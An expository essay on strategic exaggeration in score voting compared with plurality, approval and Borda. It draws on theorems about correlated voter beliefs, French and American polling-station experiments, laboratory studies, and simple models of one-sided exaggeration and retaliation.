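Whether exaggerating helps a voter depends on which candidates are likely to be nearly tied, which voters have to guess before they vote. A voter's own opinion of the candidates helps with that guess only if preferences are correlated, because it is then evidence of what everyone else thinks. Suppose other voters' rankings follow the Mallows model with φ = 0.5, and a voter who ranks the candidates X, Y, Z assumes this is the shared order. The voter should expect 57% of the others to like X best, 29% Y and 14% Z. X's most dangerous rival is then Y, the voter's own second choice.

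### Which rules reward honesty when voters expect agreement?

In *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* (NeurIPS 2023), Halpern, Li and Procaccia showed how much the effect of correlated preferences depends on the voting rule. They test whether a rule satisfies *ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility*. Each voter has beliefs about everyone's rankings and updates them based on their own ranking. A rule passes if an honest ballot always gives the voter at least as much expected utility as any other ballot, whatever utilities are consistent with their ranking. This means that no dishonest ballot can raise the chance of electing the voter's favourite, or one of their top two, and so on down the ranking.

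These beliefs are *top-choice correlated*. Suppose X and Y receive two different numbers of first choices from the other voters, and the number for every other candidate is fixed. A voter whose favourite is X must think it at least as likely that X has the larger number as that Y does. Beliefs based on the Mallows model and two other standard models of noisy rankings meet this condition, whether voters are sure that their own ranking is the true order or accept that it may be wrong.

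Plurality passes for all such beliefs, because a voter can't expect to gain by switching from their favourite, X, to another candidate, Y. For every situation in which the switch would help, there is a mirror image, with X's and Y's totals exchanged, in which it would hurt. The loss in the mirror image is at least as large as the gain, because X is the voter's favourite, and the voter thinks the mirror image is at least as likely.

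Plurality is the only *positional scoring rule* (a rule that gives fixed points for each place in a ranking) with this guarantee. Halpern and colleagues proved that with three candidates, Mallows beliefs and φ at most 0.988, every other such rule lacks it in a large enough electorate. Under these other rules, a voter can take points from Y without taking any from X. If others probably share the voter's ranking, Y is X's main rival, so moving Y to last place makes X more likely to win.

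The Borda count fails with as few as two voters. Suppose it gives 2, 1 and 0 points, our voter ranks the candidates X, Y, Z, there is one other voter, and ties are broken at random. The table shows each candidate's chance of winning when our voter votes honestly and when our voter swaps Y and Z.

| Belief about the other voter | Ballot | X wins | Y wins | Z wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rankings equally likely | X, Y, Z | 63.9% | 30.6% | 5.6% |
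| All rankings equally likely | X, Z, Y | 63.9% | 5.6% | 30.6% |
| Mallows, φ = 0.5 | X, Y, Z | 77.8% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Mallows, φ = 0.5 | X, Z, Y | 84.1% | 3.2% | 12.7% |

With uncorrelated beliefs, the dishonest ballot doesn't help X and only shifts some of Y's chance of winning to Z. With correlated beliefs, it raises X's chance by 6 points, so Borda fails the test. But it also raises Z's chance by 11 points, so the swap benefits a voter only if they rate Y less than 36% of the way up from their worst candidate to their best.

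Plurality's guarantee covers only voters who expect their favourite to do at least as well as any other candidate, and a poll can change that expectation. Suppose a voter who prefers X to Y and Y to Z learns that X has 5% support while Y and Z have 47% each. That voter no longer holds top-choice correlated beliefs and has the usual reason to vote for Y.

### Does the result carry over to score ballots?

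The theorem covers ranked rules, not score voting, where voters choose how many points to give each candidate. But the same reasoning applies more strongly to score voting, because a voter can lower Y's score without raising Z's.

Suppose the other voter in the example gives scores of 10, 5 and 0 in order of preference. If our voter gives X 10 and the other two 0, X has a 92.9% chance of winning, Y 4.8% and Z 2.4%. This is the best ballot for anyone whose second choice is less than 92% of the way up from their last choice to their first. With uncorrelated beliefs, that cut-off is 80%. In a large electorate, the cut-off is 50% with uncorrelated beliefs and close to 100% with these correlated beliefs, because a near-tie between X and Y becomes far more likely than any other.

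Correlation also makes a voter's ballot less likely to matter. With 100 other voters who score in the same way, the chance that X and Y tie exactly for first place is about 1 in 70 if all rankings are equally likely, but about 1 in 6,000 under the Mallows model, because X is usually well ahead. Voters who think they are typical have a clearer idea of whom to exaggerate against, but less to gain from exaggerating.

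Voters still have an incentive to use the full scale, however strongly their preferences are correlated. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) studied rules that add up reported utilities between 0 and 1, possibly giving some voters more weight. They proved that a voter with no more than half the total weight never loses by reporting 1 for their best candidate and 0 for their worst, and gains on average if the others are honest. This holds for any correlation between utilities, as long as every combination of them is possible.

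This result is about stretching a ballot to the ends of the scale, which an honest normalised ballot already does. It doesn't show how a voter should score the candidates in between. The theorem also requires every combination to be possible, which excludes voters with identical interests. It is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that honest scoring can be an equilibrium when everyone receives the same payoff.

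### Two pairs of similar candidates

Correlation can even give voters a reason to misstate the order of their preferences, as in the earlier race between two liberals, L1 and L2, and two conservatives, C1 and C2, in which the candidates in each pair finish almost level. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* suggests how this could happen. In its example, the country is evenly divided, all the other voters see no difference between the two candidates in each pair, and rain will reduce turnout on one side, but nobody knows which.

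Suppose a voter has utilities of 10 for L1, 9 for L2, 1 for C1 and 0 for C2. Suppose also that 48% of near-ties are between the liberals, 48% are between the conservatives, and each of the four liberal–conservative pairs accounts for 1%. The earlier formula for the worth of a point gives 0.67 for L1, −0.31 for L2, 0.31 for C1 and −0.67 for C2.

| Scores for L1, L2, C1, C2 | Value of the ballot |
|---|---|
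| 10, 0, 10, 0 | **9.8** |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 6.7 |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 (honest) | 4.2 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 3.6 |

The best ballot gives C1 a 10 and L2 a 0, although the voter likes L2 far more. The same ballot is best under approval voting, with 1 in place of 10. A plurality voter can influence only one of the two contests, and an honest vote for L1 is worth more than a vote for C1.

The correlation has to be very strong. With these utilities, if liberal–conservative near-ties make up more than about 10.5% of all near-ties, the best ballot gives both liberals 10 and both conservatives 0. Voters would also need to know how the candidates' results are correlated, which they can't learn from published polls.

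Even without correlation, a voter can gain by scoring a less-preferred candidate above a more-preferred one. Suppose a poll shows four candidates' support in the proportions 100, 80, 70 and 10, and a voter's utilities for them are 0, 20, a very high number and 25. The voter should give top scores to the second and third candidates but not the fourth, even though they prefer the fourth to the second. The fourth candidate can be in contention only if the poll was badly wrong. In that case any of the others could be the rival, and their average utility is above the fourth's 25. Such cases matter little in practice, since allowing misordered ballots changed expected utility by only about one part in a thousand in simulations with four and five candidates.

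### How often could a group gain?

A single voter rarely decides a large election, so Green-Armytage counts how often a group could vote strategically to elect a candidate they all prefer to the original winner, while everyone else votes honestly. In impartial culture with three candidates and 99 voters, this is possible in 95% of plurality elections and 99% of approval and score elections.

He also distinguishes two ways of exaggerating. *Compromising* means raising the challenger, and *burying* means lowering the leader. The next table shows how often each would be enough on its own when there are three candidates.

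| Preferences | Strategy | Plurality | Approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture, 29 voters | Any | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| | Compromising | 70% | 45% | 48% |
| | Burying | 0% | 61% | 64% |
| Spatial model, four issues, 99 voters | Any | 21% | 47% | 47% |
| | Compromising | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| | Burying | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| American survey ratings | Any | 29% | 58% | 59% |
| | Compromising | 29% | 22% | 22% |
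| | Burying | 0% | 50% | 45% |

(Compromising slightly exceeds the total in two plurality cells because of sampling error.)

Compared with impartial culture, spatial and survey preferences reduce opportunities for strategic voting most under plurality, leaving score voting about twice as vulnerable as plurality. Most of the difference comes from burying, which is impossible under plurality because a voter who doesn't support the leader has no support to withdraw. In the spatial model, burying works three times as often as compromising under score voting, probably because a leader with broad appeal gets a good score even from voters who prefer someone else.

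Score voting's vulnerability to strategic voting looks closer to plurality's in German data than in the American data. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, built 126,637 three-candidate elections from surveys held between 1977 and 2008 in which Germans rated politicians. A group could have gained by voting strategically in 23% of elections under plurality, 28% under approval voting and 30% under score voting with normalised ballots. The German study kept voters who rated candidates equally, while the American one dropped them, so the contrast may not be entirely due to the countries' politics.

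If the German voters had submitted their raw ratings, a group could have gained by voting strategically in 82% of elections. So most of the incentive to exaggerate disappears once everyone uses the full scale. Raw ratings always elected the utilitarian winner because the study treated them as utilities. Normalised ratings did so 95.5% of the time, compared with 90.3% for plurality.

Across the 54 rules in the study, resistance to strategy in the German data correlated at 0.99 with resistance in the American data, but only at 0.57 with resistance under impartial culture. This is further evidence that uncorrelated electorates are poorly suited to comparing the rules.

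### When does agreement leave nothing to gain?

Enough agreement among voters can remove the opportunity to manipulate the result, as in the earlier model where some voters share one ranking and the rest have random rankings. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, showed that the change is abrupt. As the electorate grows, the chance that some group can manipulate the result approaches 100% if agreement is below a critical level and 0% if it is above. The chance converges exponentially fast, so the threshold matters even in electorates of moderate size.

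With three candidates, the threshold for plurality is 1/7. The shared favourite then gets the votes of the 1/7 who agree and a third of the other 6/7, for a total of 3/7. Half of that 6/7, also 3/7 of all voters, prefer any given rival to the shared favourite. If they all vote for that rival, the result is a tie. With slightly more agreement, the voters who prefer the rival lose however they vote.

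Durand's later thresholds for other ranked rules show that Borda needs more agreement than plurality, especially when there are many candidates:

| Candidates | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 50% |
| 10 | 29% | 73% |

As the number of candidates grows, the plurality threshold approaches a third, while the Borda threshold approaches 100%. Each extra candidate makes one place in the ranking worth a smaller share of a Borda ballot, so voters who agree that X is best and Y second give X a proportionally smaller lead over Y. Instant-runoff voting has a threshold of zero, so any amount of agreement is enough in a large electorate. The Borda thresholds are also estimates for score voting when honest scores are evenly spaced.

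### How much does the deciding voter gain?

Counting opportunities treats a tiny gain for a huge group the same as a large gain for a few people. Wolk and colleagues instead measure *Pivotal Voter Strategic Incentive*. For each simulated election, they choose a faction and a strategy. For most strategies under plurality and approval voting, the faction consists of everyone who prefers the runner-up to the winner, so this is one-sided strategy. Its members adopt the strategy one at a time, starting with those who have most to gain, until the winner changes. The voter who tips the result is the pivotal voter, and the incentive is

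(utility of the new winner − utility of the old winner) / (utility of the favourite − average utility),

all measured for that voter and averaged over all elections. Elections in which the winner never changes count as zero. Suppose the pivotal voter's favourite is worth 10 and the average candidate 5, and the strategy replaces a winner worth 4 with one worth 8. The incentive in that election is 80%. If this happened in one election out of ten and nothing changed in the others, the average would be 8%.

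With six candidates and clustered preferences, the largest incentive to vote strategically under plurality was 14%, for abandoning one's favourite to support the preferred frontrunner. Under approval voting it was 10%, for moving the cut-off to between the two most popular candidates. The study measured these incentives against honest or poll-aware voting, whichever gave better results, so the figures may leave out part of the gain from no longer voting honestly. The incentives were broadly similar in the study's other voter models.

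The study did not test ordinary score voting, and STAR voting's incentive of only 2% can't be applied to it because STAR adds a runoff. Equal Vote's *gaming the vote* ranks score voting second to last, though about five times better than plurality. However, that ranking uses Quinn's older ratio of how often strategy helps to how often it backfires, which doesn't measure the size of the gain.

A simple calculation suggests how score voting would compare. In a race with two frontrunners, a voter's expected gain from strategy is proportional to how much it widens the gap between them on the ballot, as a share of a full vote, multiplied by the voter's utility gap between them, as a fraction of the scale. The table applies this to three candidates and assumes that honest approval voters use the midpoint cut-off.

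| Voter's situation | Plurality | Approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated utilities, any two candidates equally likely to be the frontrunners (average) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Frontrunners worth 10 and 7, third candidate worth 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Frontrunners worth 9 and 0, third candidate worth 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Frontrunners worth 10 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With uncorrelated utilities, the incentive is largest under plurality, smaller under score voting and smallest under approval voting, as in the simulations. Correlation can reverse this order. When the frontrunners appeal to the same voters, plurality voters have no reason to be strategic, while score and approval voters do. When a voter's favourite is a weaker candidate who resembles one frontrunner, the incentive under plurality is ten times as large as under score voting. Score voting never has the largest incentive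 in these cases, because voters have the most room to exaggerate when their honest scores for the two frontrunners are close, and those voters care little which one wins.

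## How do real voters use the scale, and would exaggeration stay one-sided?

Most participants in score voting experiments have used the middle of the scale, even for candidates who could win. Exaggeration therefore looks fairly rare, but a small group of exaggerators can still change a close election if they are all on one side. Researchers know much more about how many voters exaggerate than about how evenly the exaggerators divide between the frontrunners.

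### What did French voters do with the grades?

French researchers call score voting "evaluative voting" and test it at polling stations on election day. For *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (2021), Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon invited voters at four stations to fill in an approval ballot and a score ballot after their official vote in the first round of the 2017 presidential election, which had eleven candidates. They assigned the score ballots' scales at random. In Hérouville-Saint-Clair, a town in Normandy, 661 people took part, 56% of those who voted there.

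| Hérouville ballots | Scale 0–3 | Scale 0–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used only the top and bottom grades, all candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Used only the top and bottom grades, five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Used both ends of the scale at least once | 83.5% | 65.0% |

A committed exaggerator would use only the ends of either scale. Because the researchers assigned the scales at random, each scale should have had about the same share of such voters. The fall from 18% to 8.7% therefore suggests that many people who used only the ends of the shorter scale weren't exaggerating but found no middle grade that fitted their opinion. Probably fewer than one voter in ten exaggerated about all five major candidates. Others may have exaggerated only about the two they thought most likely to win, and this count would not include them.

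Voters gave middle grades to some candidates much more often than to others. Among those who did not approve Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, only 7% gave her a middle grade on either scale. Among those who did not approve the centrist Emmanuel Macron, 40% gave him one on the shorter scale and 45% on the longer. Macron and two left-wing candidates, Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Benoît Hamon, had the highest average scores and received the most middle grades. A race between any two of them would have resembled the earlier electorate with similar frontrunners, in which exaggerators have the most to gain. Most of Le Pen's opponents could not exaggerate against her because they had already given her the lowest grade.

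In Strasbourg, 1,016 voters tested scales of three or four grades that started at either 0 or −1. Blanks counted as the lowest grade. On the three-grade scales, the average for the little-known Jacques Cheminade was 0.14 points above the minimum when the scale started at 0 and 0.37 when it started at −1. By the same measure, Le Pen's average barely changed, from 0.15 to 0.18. Voters seem to have been reluctant to give negative grades to candidates they knew little about, so including a negative grade on the scale mainly helped candidates who couldn't win.

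Including a negative grade also raised some major candidates' average scores, measured from the bottom of the scale. On the four-grade scales, Mélenchon's average rose from 1.57 to 1.79 points above the minimum and Hamon's from 1.48 to 1.74. A strategic voter would readily give a rival −1. If honest voters are reluctant to do so, a negative grade could widen the difference between honest and strategic ballots, although we can't confirm this from average scores.

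Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2018), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, also found that negative grades changed the results. Of the 4,319 voters invited to their experiment during the 2012 presidential election, 2,340 took part. They found no evidence that a scale of 0 to 20 gave different results from one of 0 to 2, but the longer scale led to more contradictions, in which a voter scored a candidate they had not approved above one they had.

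These effects may depend on having real candidates. *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* compares the 2012 ballots with a laboratory experiment in which money determined people's preferences. It reports that laboratory participants used the different scales in similar ways, but voters on election day did not.

### Does a shorter scale bring honest and exaggerated ballots closer?

Strategic voters have equivalent ballots however many grades there are, so shortening the scale can only change what honest voters do. The Quinn–Smith model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose honest voters divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bands, one for each grade. With g grades, the average honest weight is

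w = (g + 1) / (3g).

| Number of grades | Honest weight | Lead that makes A safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (approval voting) | 0.50 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 2.75 to 1 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 3 to 1 |

Shorter scales help honest voters on average, because rounding moves more of their scores to the ends. Cutting the scale from four grades to two helps more than cutting it from eleven to four. But some voters can lose influence. A voter who would give the two frontrunners 10 and 7 out of 10 would give them 3 and 2 on a 0–3 scale, which counts as a third of a vote between them. Under approval voting, the same voter would probably approve both and have no effect on which of them finishes ahead.

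The French results also suggest that the length of the scale makes little difference. As a fraction of the maximum, Macron's average was 0.48 with four grades and 0.45 with six, and François Fillon, the conservative candidate, averaged 0.19 with both. None of the five major candidates had significantly different averages on the two scales.

The greater use of middle grades on the longer scale is partly arithmetic. Of the voters who approved Macron, 44% gave him a middle grade on the shorter scale and 73% on the longer one. If all those middle grades had been one grade below the top, his approvers would have given him an average of 85% of the maximum on both scales.

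Baujard and colleagues object that longer scales give voters unequal influence, because more of them never use the top grade. In Hérouville, the share who didn't use the full scale rose from 16.5% with four grades to 35% with six. But a voter who stops one grade short loses a third of a vote with four grades and only a fifth with six, so the minimum loss, averaged over all voters, was about 5.5% of a vote on the shorter scale and 7% on the longer one. The total influence lost therefore needn't have grown nearly as fast as the share of voters who lost some.

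### Do American score ballots look honest?

Supporters of score voting asked people leaving the polls in the 2004 US presidential election to score the candidates from 0 to 99. According to *Range voting encourages honesty (executive summary)*, about three quarters cast a ballot that did not consist entirely of top scores, bottom scores and deliberate blanks. *Honesty and Strategy in real-world voters* describes the ballots as roughly half honesty and half strategy. It adds that none of 36 voters in a 2006 poll on the race for Texas governor cast an approval-style ballot, though two cast ballots that might count as strategic.

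These are weak estimates of how many people would vote honestly in a real election. The ballots decided nothing, the pages appear on a website that campaigns for score voting, and neither page gives the number of people in the 2004 poll. The three-quarters figure also counts too many voters as unstrategic. It would include someone who gave John Kerry 99, George W. Bush 0 and Ralph Nader 40, although that ballot has full influence on the contest between the two frontrunners.

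*Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) analysed a larger survey, with responses from 2,347 Americans in the days before the 2016 presidential election. The Center for Election Science designed the survey, which asked people to vote on a 0–5 scale and also to assess the candidates honestly on the same scale. About half the respondents saw four candidates and the others saw nine.

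The two sets of scores had very similar distributions, and many ballots used middle grades, so Igersheim and colleagues conclude that people voted with little or no strategy. The averages differed somewhat, and with nine candidates the average was 1.78 on the ballots and 1.41 in the honest assessments. People may also have matched their answers because they gave both in the same survey.

With nine candidates, Bernie Sanders won the score vote with an average of 2.72 to Hillary Clinton's 2.32, and the honest assessments also favoured him. Clinton beat him by 31% to 20% under plurality and by only 39.8% to 39.3% under approval voting. Score voting therefore identified the candidate with the highest honest ratings more clearly than the other rules did. But Clinton would have won the score vote if her first-choice supporters had lowered their scores for Sanders by an average of 1.3 points and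 everyone else had kept the same scores.

Under approval voting, almost three quarters of the survey respondents who approved anyone approved only one of the four candidates, and about half approved only one of the nine. In the French experiments, the share approving only one candidate never exceeded 25%. Approval voting therefore probably protects a leader better when voters behave like the Americans, because fewer of them approve both frontrunners.

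The ballots in such surveys decide nothing, but that might not matter much. In *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments*, Artiga Gonzalez, Granic and colleagues (2024) found that incentives made no difference to how a representative sample of 1,240 Dutch people voted in an online experiment. But they compared approval with plurality voting, and score voters have more room to change their ballots when something is at stake.

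### How do plurality and approval compare in the laboratory?

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, ran experiments with plurality, approval voting and the Borda count. Participants played best responses most often under plurality. They also voted sincerely most often under plurality and least often under Borda, with approval voting in between. Butler and Lin (2020), in *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System*, say the participants were New York University students and summarise the experiments as finding plurality less manipulable and more socially efficient than approval voting.

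Other experiments favour approval voting. *The Problem of the Divided Majority* (Granic, 2016) reports an experiment in which groups of seven held eight elections in a row. In each group, two participants liked A best, three liked B and two liked C. Everyone earned 100 units if their favourite won and 80 if D won. If B won, the four who didn't support it earned only 40 each, their worst outcome.

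When participants knew one another's preferences, groups mostly elected D, the best candidate for the group as a whole. Without that information, groups using approval voting still elected D at high rates, while groups using plurality almost never did. B rarely won under either rule once people had some experience, so plurality groups usually settled on A or C. This design favors approval voting because D is a good compromise but nobody's first choice.

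We can use Granic's payoffs to work out what one-sided strategy would do, including under score voting. We assume that honest approval voters approve their favourite and D, and that honest scores run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Everyone honest | B's three supporters strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | B wins with 3 votes, against 2 each for A and C | B still wins |
| Approval | D wins with 7 approvals, against 3 for B | D wins by 4 to 3 |
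| Score | D wins with 4.67 points, against 3.67 for C | B wins with 3 points, against 2.67 for each rival |

D still wins under approval voting when the opposing voters are strategic, because all four other voters give D a full approval. Under score voting, they give D only two thirds of a point each, which is enough to beat honest opponents but not strategic ones. If the four notice the problem, only two of them need to give D full marks for D to win by 3.33 to 3. Under plurality, all four would have to vote for the same candidate.

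*Voting for Compromises* supports Granic's finding on a larger scale. In its three experiments, with 5,820 participants in total, plurality often selected self-interested options, while approval voting favoured fairer and more efficient ones. None of these experiments settles how score voting would do, but they suggest that people can handle its simplest strategy, which is to give one frontrunner the top score and the other the bottom score. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* finds that voters in the laboratory behave strategically as long as the calculations aren't too demanding, and this strategy takes very little calculation.

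### Does one side exaggerate more than the other?

There is little direct evidence on whether exaggeration would stay one-sided. A good test would compare how much each frontrunner's supporters change their honest scores when they vote. The main comparison by Igersheim and colleagues pools all respondents, which would dilute any exaggeration by one side. The French figures break down middle grades by the candidate who received them rather than by the voter's favourite.

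Even a low rate of exaggeration could change the winner if it is concentrated on one side. In Hérouville, 8.7% of voters used only the ends of the 0–5 scale for major candidates. If all of them supported the trailing candidate in a 55–45 race, they would make up 19% of that side. That would be enough to change the winner in the Quinn–Smith model, where the threshold is 11%, but not in the earlier calculation for Hollande and Sarkozy, which used grades from a real poll and had a threshold of 44%.

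Kube and Puppe's *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?* gives some indirect evidence from an experiment with the Borda count. Surprisingly few people manipulated their ballots, even when they knew they had better information than others about everyone's preferences. Significantly more did so once they could also see how the others had voted. A faction with accurate polling might therefore exaggerate more than its opponents, but in a public campaign both sides usually see the same polls. Lehtinen likewise saw no particular reason for strategic voters to be concentrated in one faction.

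### Would the other side retaliate?

The argument for retaliation is that A's supporters have the same tactic available and a strong reason to use it once they see that B might win. If all of them exaggerate too, A wins if it has more supporters. But retaliation may need to be widespread. If a fraction r of A's supporters retaliate against a fully strategic B side, A wins when

r > (n_B/n_A − w) / (1 − w).

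| Honest split between A and B | Retaliation needed if w = 0.33 | Retaliation needed if w = 0.62, as for Hollande's supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 73% | 52% |
| 60–40 | 50% | 12% |
| 70–30 | 14% | None |

If some voters on both sides exaggerate, the difference between the two sides' rates matters most. With w at one third and a 55–45 split, A and B tie if 40% of A's supporters and 60% of B's exaggerate. A's supporters therefore don't need to match B's rate exactly for A to win, but in a close race a moderate difference can still change the winner.

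A's supporters also have to learn about the threat in time, and B's supporters could hide it by answering polls honestly and exaggerating only on election day. After one surprise, A's side would probably be more careful at the next election, but B's side would have no reason to become honest, since exaggerating would still be each supporter's best tactic in a two-way race. If A's side retaliates, both sides will probably vote as they would under approval voting. This protects a majority's favourite but can defeat a utilitarian winner whose supporters are a minority with stronger feelings.

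In *Voter coordination in elections* (2023), Durand, Macé and Núñez simulated how voters adjust to a series of polls under plurality and approval voting. They generated 10,000 three-candidate elections, each starting from a random first poll. After each poll, some voters switched to their best ballot given the polls so far. When a Condorcet winner existed, that candidate won 99.96% of the time under approval voting and 66.1% of the time under plurality.

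Under plurality, if the first poll leaves the Condorcet winner out of the main race, which happens a third of the time, that candidate never recovers in later polls. Approval voters can support an outsider without giving up their vote between the leaders, so an outsider with broad support can recover. When there was no Condorcet winner, votes settled into a steady pattern in only 19.3% of elections under approval, but always did under plurality.

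Approval voting still had a clear advantage when half the voters ignored the polls and voted only for their favourite. It also lost less utility than plurality when everyone was strategic. The all-strategic results should carry over to score voting, because strategic voters use approval and score ballots in the same way. The results with honest voters don't carry over so easily, since honest score voters may give a rival frontrunner several points. Durand and colleagues also didn't simulate one candidate's supporters ignoring the polls while the other's responded. Their simulations show that adjustment can work well, but they didn't test whether an honest side would adjust.

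Advocates of score voting doubt that everyone would eventually exaggerate. *Honesty and Strategy in real-world voters* accepts that voters would become more strategic with experience, but predicts that many would still be partly honest after a hundred years. Baujard and colleagues also expect more strategy if a country adopted score voting, because parties and the media would probably discuss how to use it. If honesty persists, score voting keeps its main advantage over approval voting, but one-sided exaggeration remains possible.

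### Do honest voters know what they are giving up?

The fairness dispute is partly about whether honest voters accept their smaller influence. Sylvain Spinelli, the president of a French association that promotes a scale from −2 to 2, describes voters who avoid the ends of the scale as "abstaining just a bit" and letting others decide. People sometimes give up influence willingly. *Honesty and Strategy in real-world voters* notes that about a third of American voters register as independents, although in most states this prevents them from voting in party primaries. But that loss of influence is easier to see than the loss from giving a middle score.

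Spinelli also accepts that voters could confuse score voting with marking schoolwork. Teachers have no reason to use only the highest and lowest marks, and French schools use the same 0–20 scale that some voters tried in 2012. In the 2017 experiment, more than a third of the voters using a six-grade scale didn't give even their favourite the top grade. Some may have wanted to partly abstain, but others may have been judging whether any candidate deserved full marks, without realising that this weakened their vote.

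There is some evidence that the ballot misleads people. *How People Understand Voting Rules* (Baujard, Brunetti and colleagues, 2024), a study of score voting and majority judgment, reports that a sizable group failed to understand how at least one of these rules combines the ballots. Under majority judgment, people who understood this better used more extreme grades. If the same is true of score voting, some middle scores are mistakes that better instructions would prevent.

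The count could also normalise each ballot automatically, which would restore the influence voters lose by giving their favourite only 4 out of 5. This still wouldn't guarantee a full vote between the frontrunners if other candidates were running.

Voters who understand this may still accept only part of the loss. Someone who scores A at 10 and B at 7 may be happy to defer to people with stronger preferences, but not to people who are pretending to have them. Knowing how much the other side was likely to exaggerate could help voters make a better-informed choice, but it would also give them a reason to stop voting honestly.
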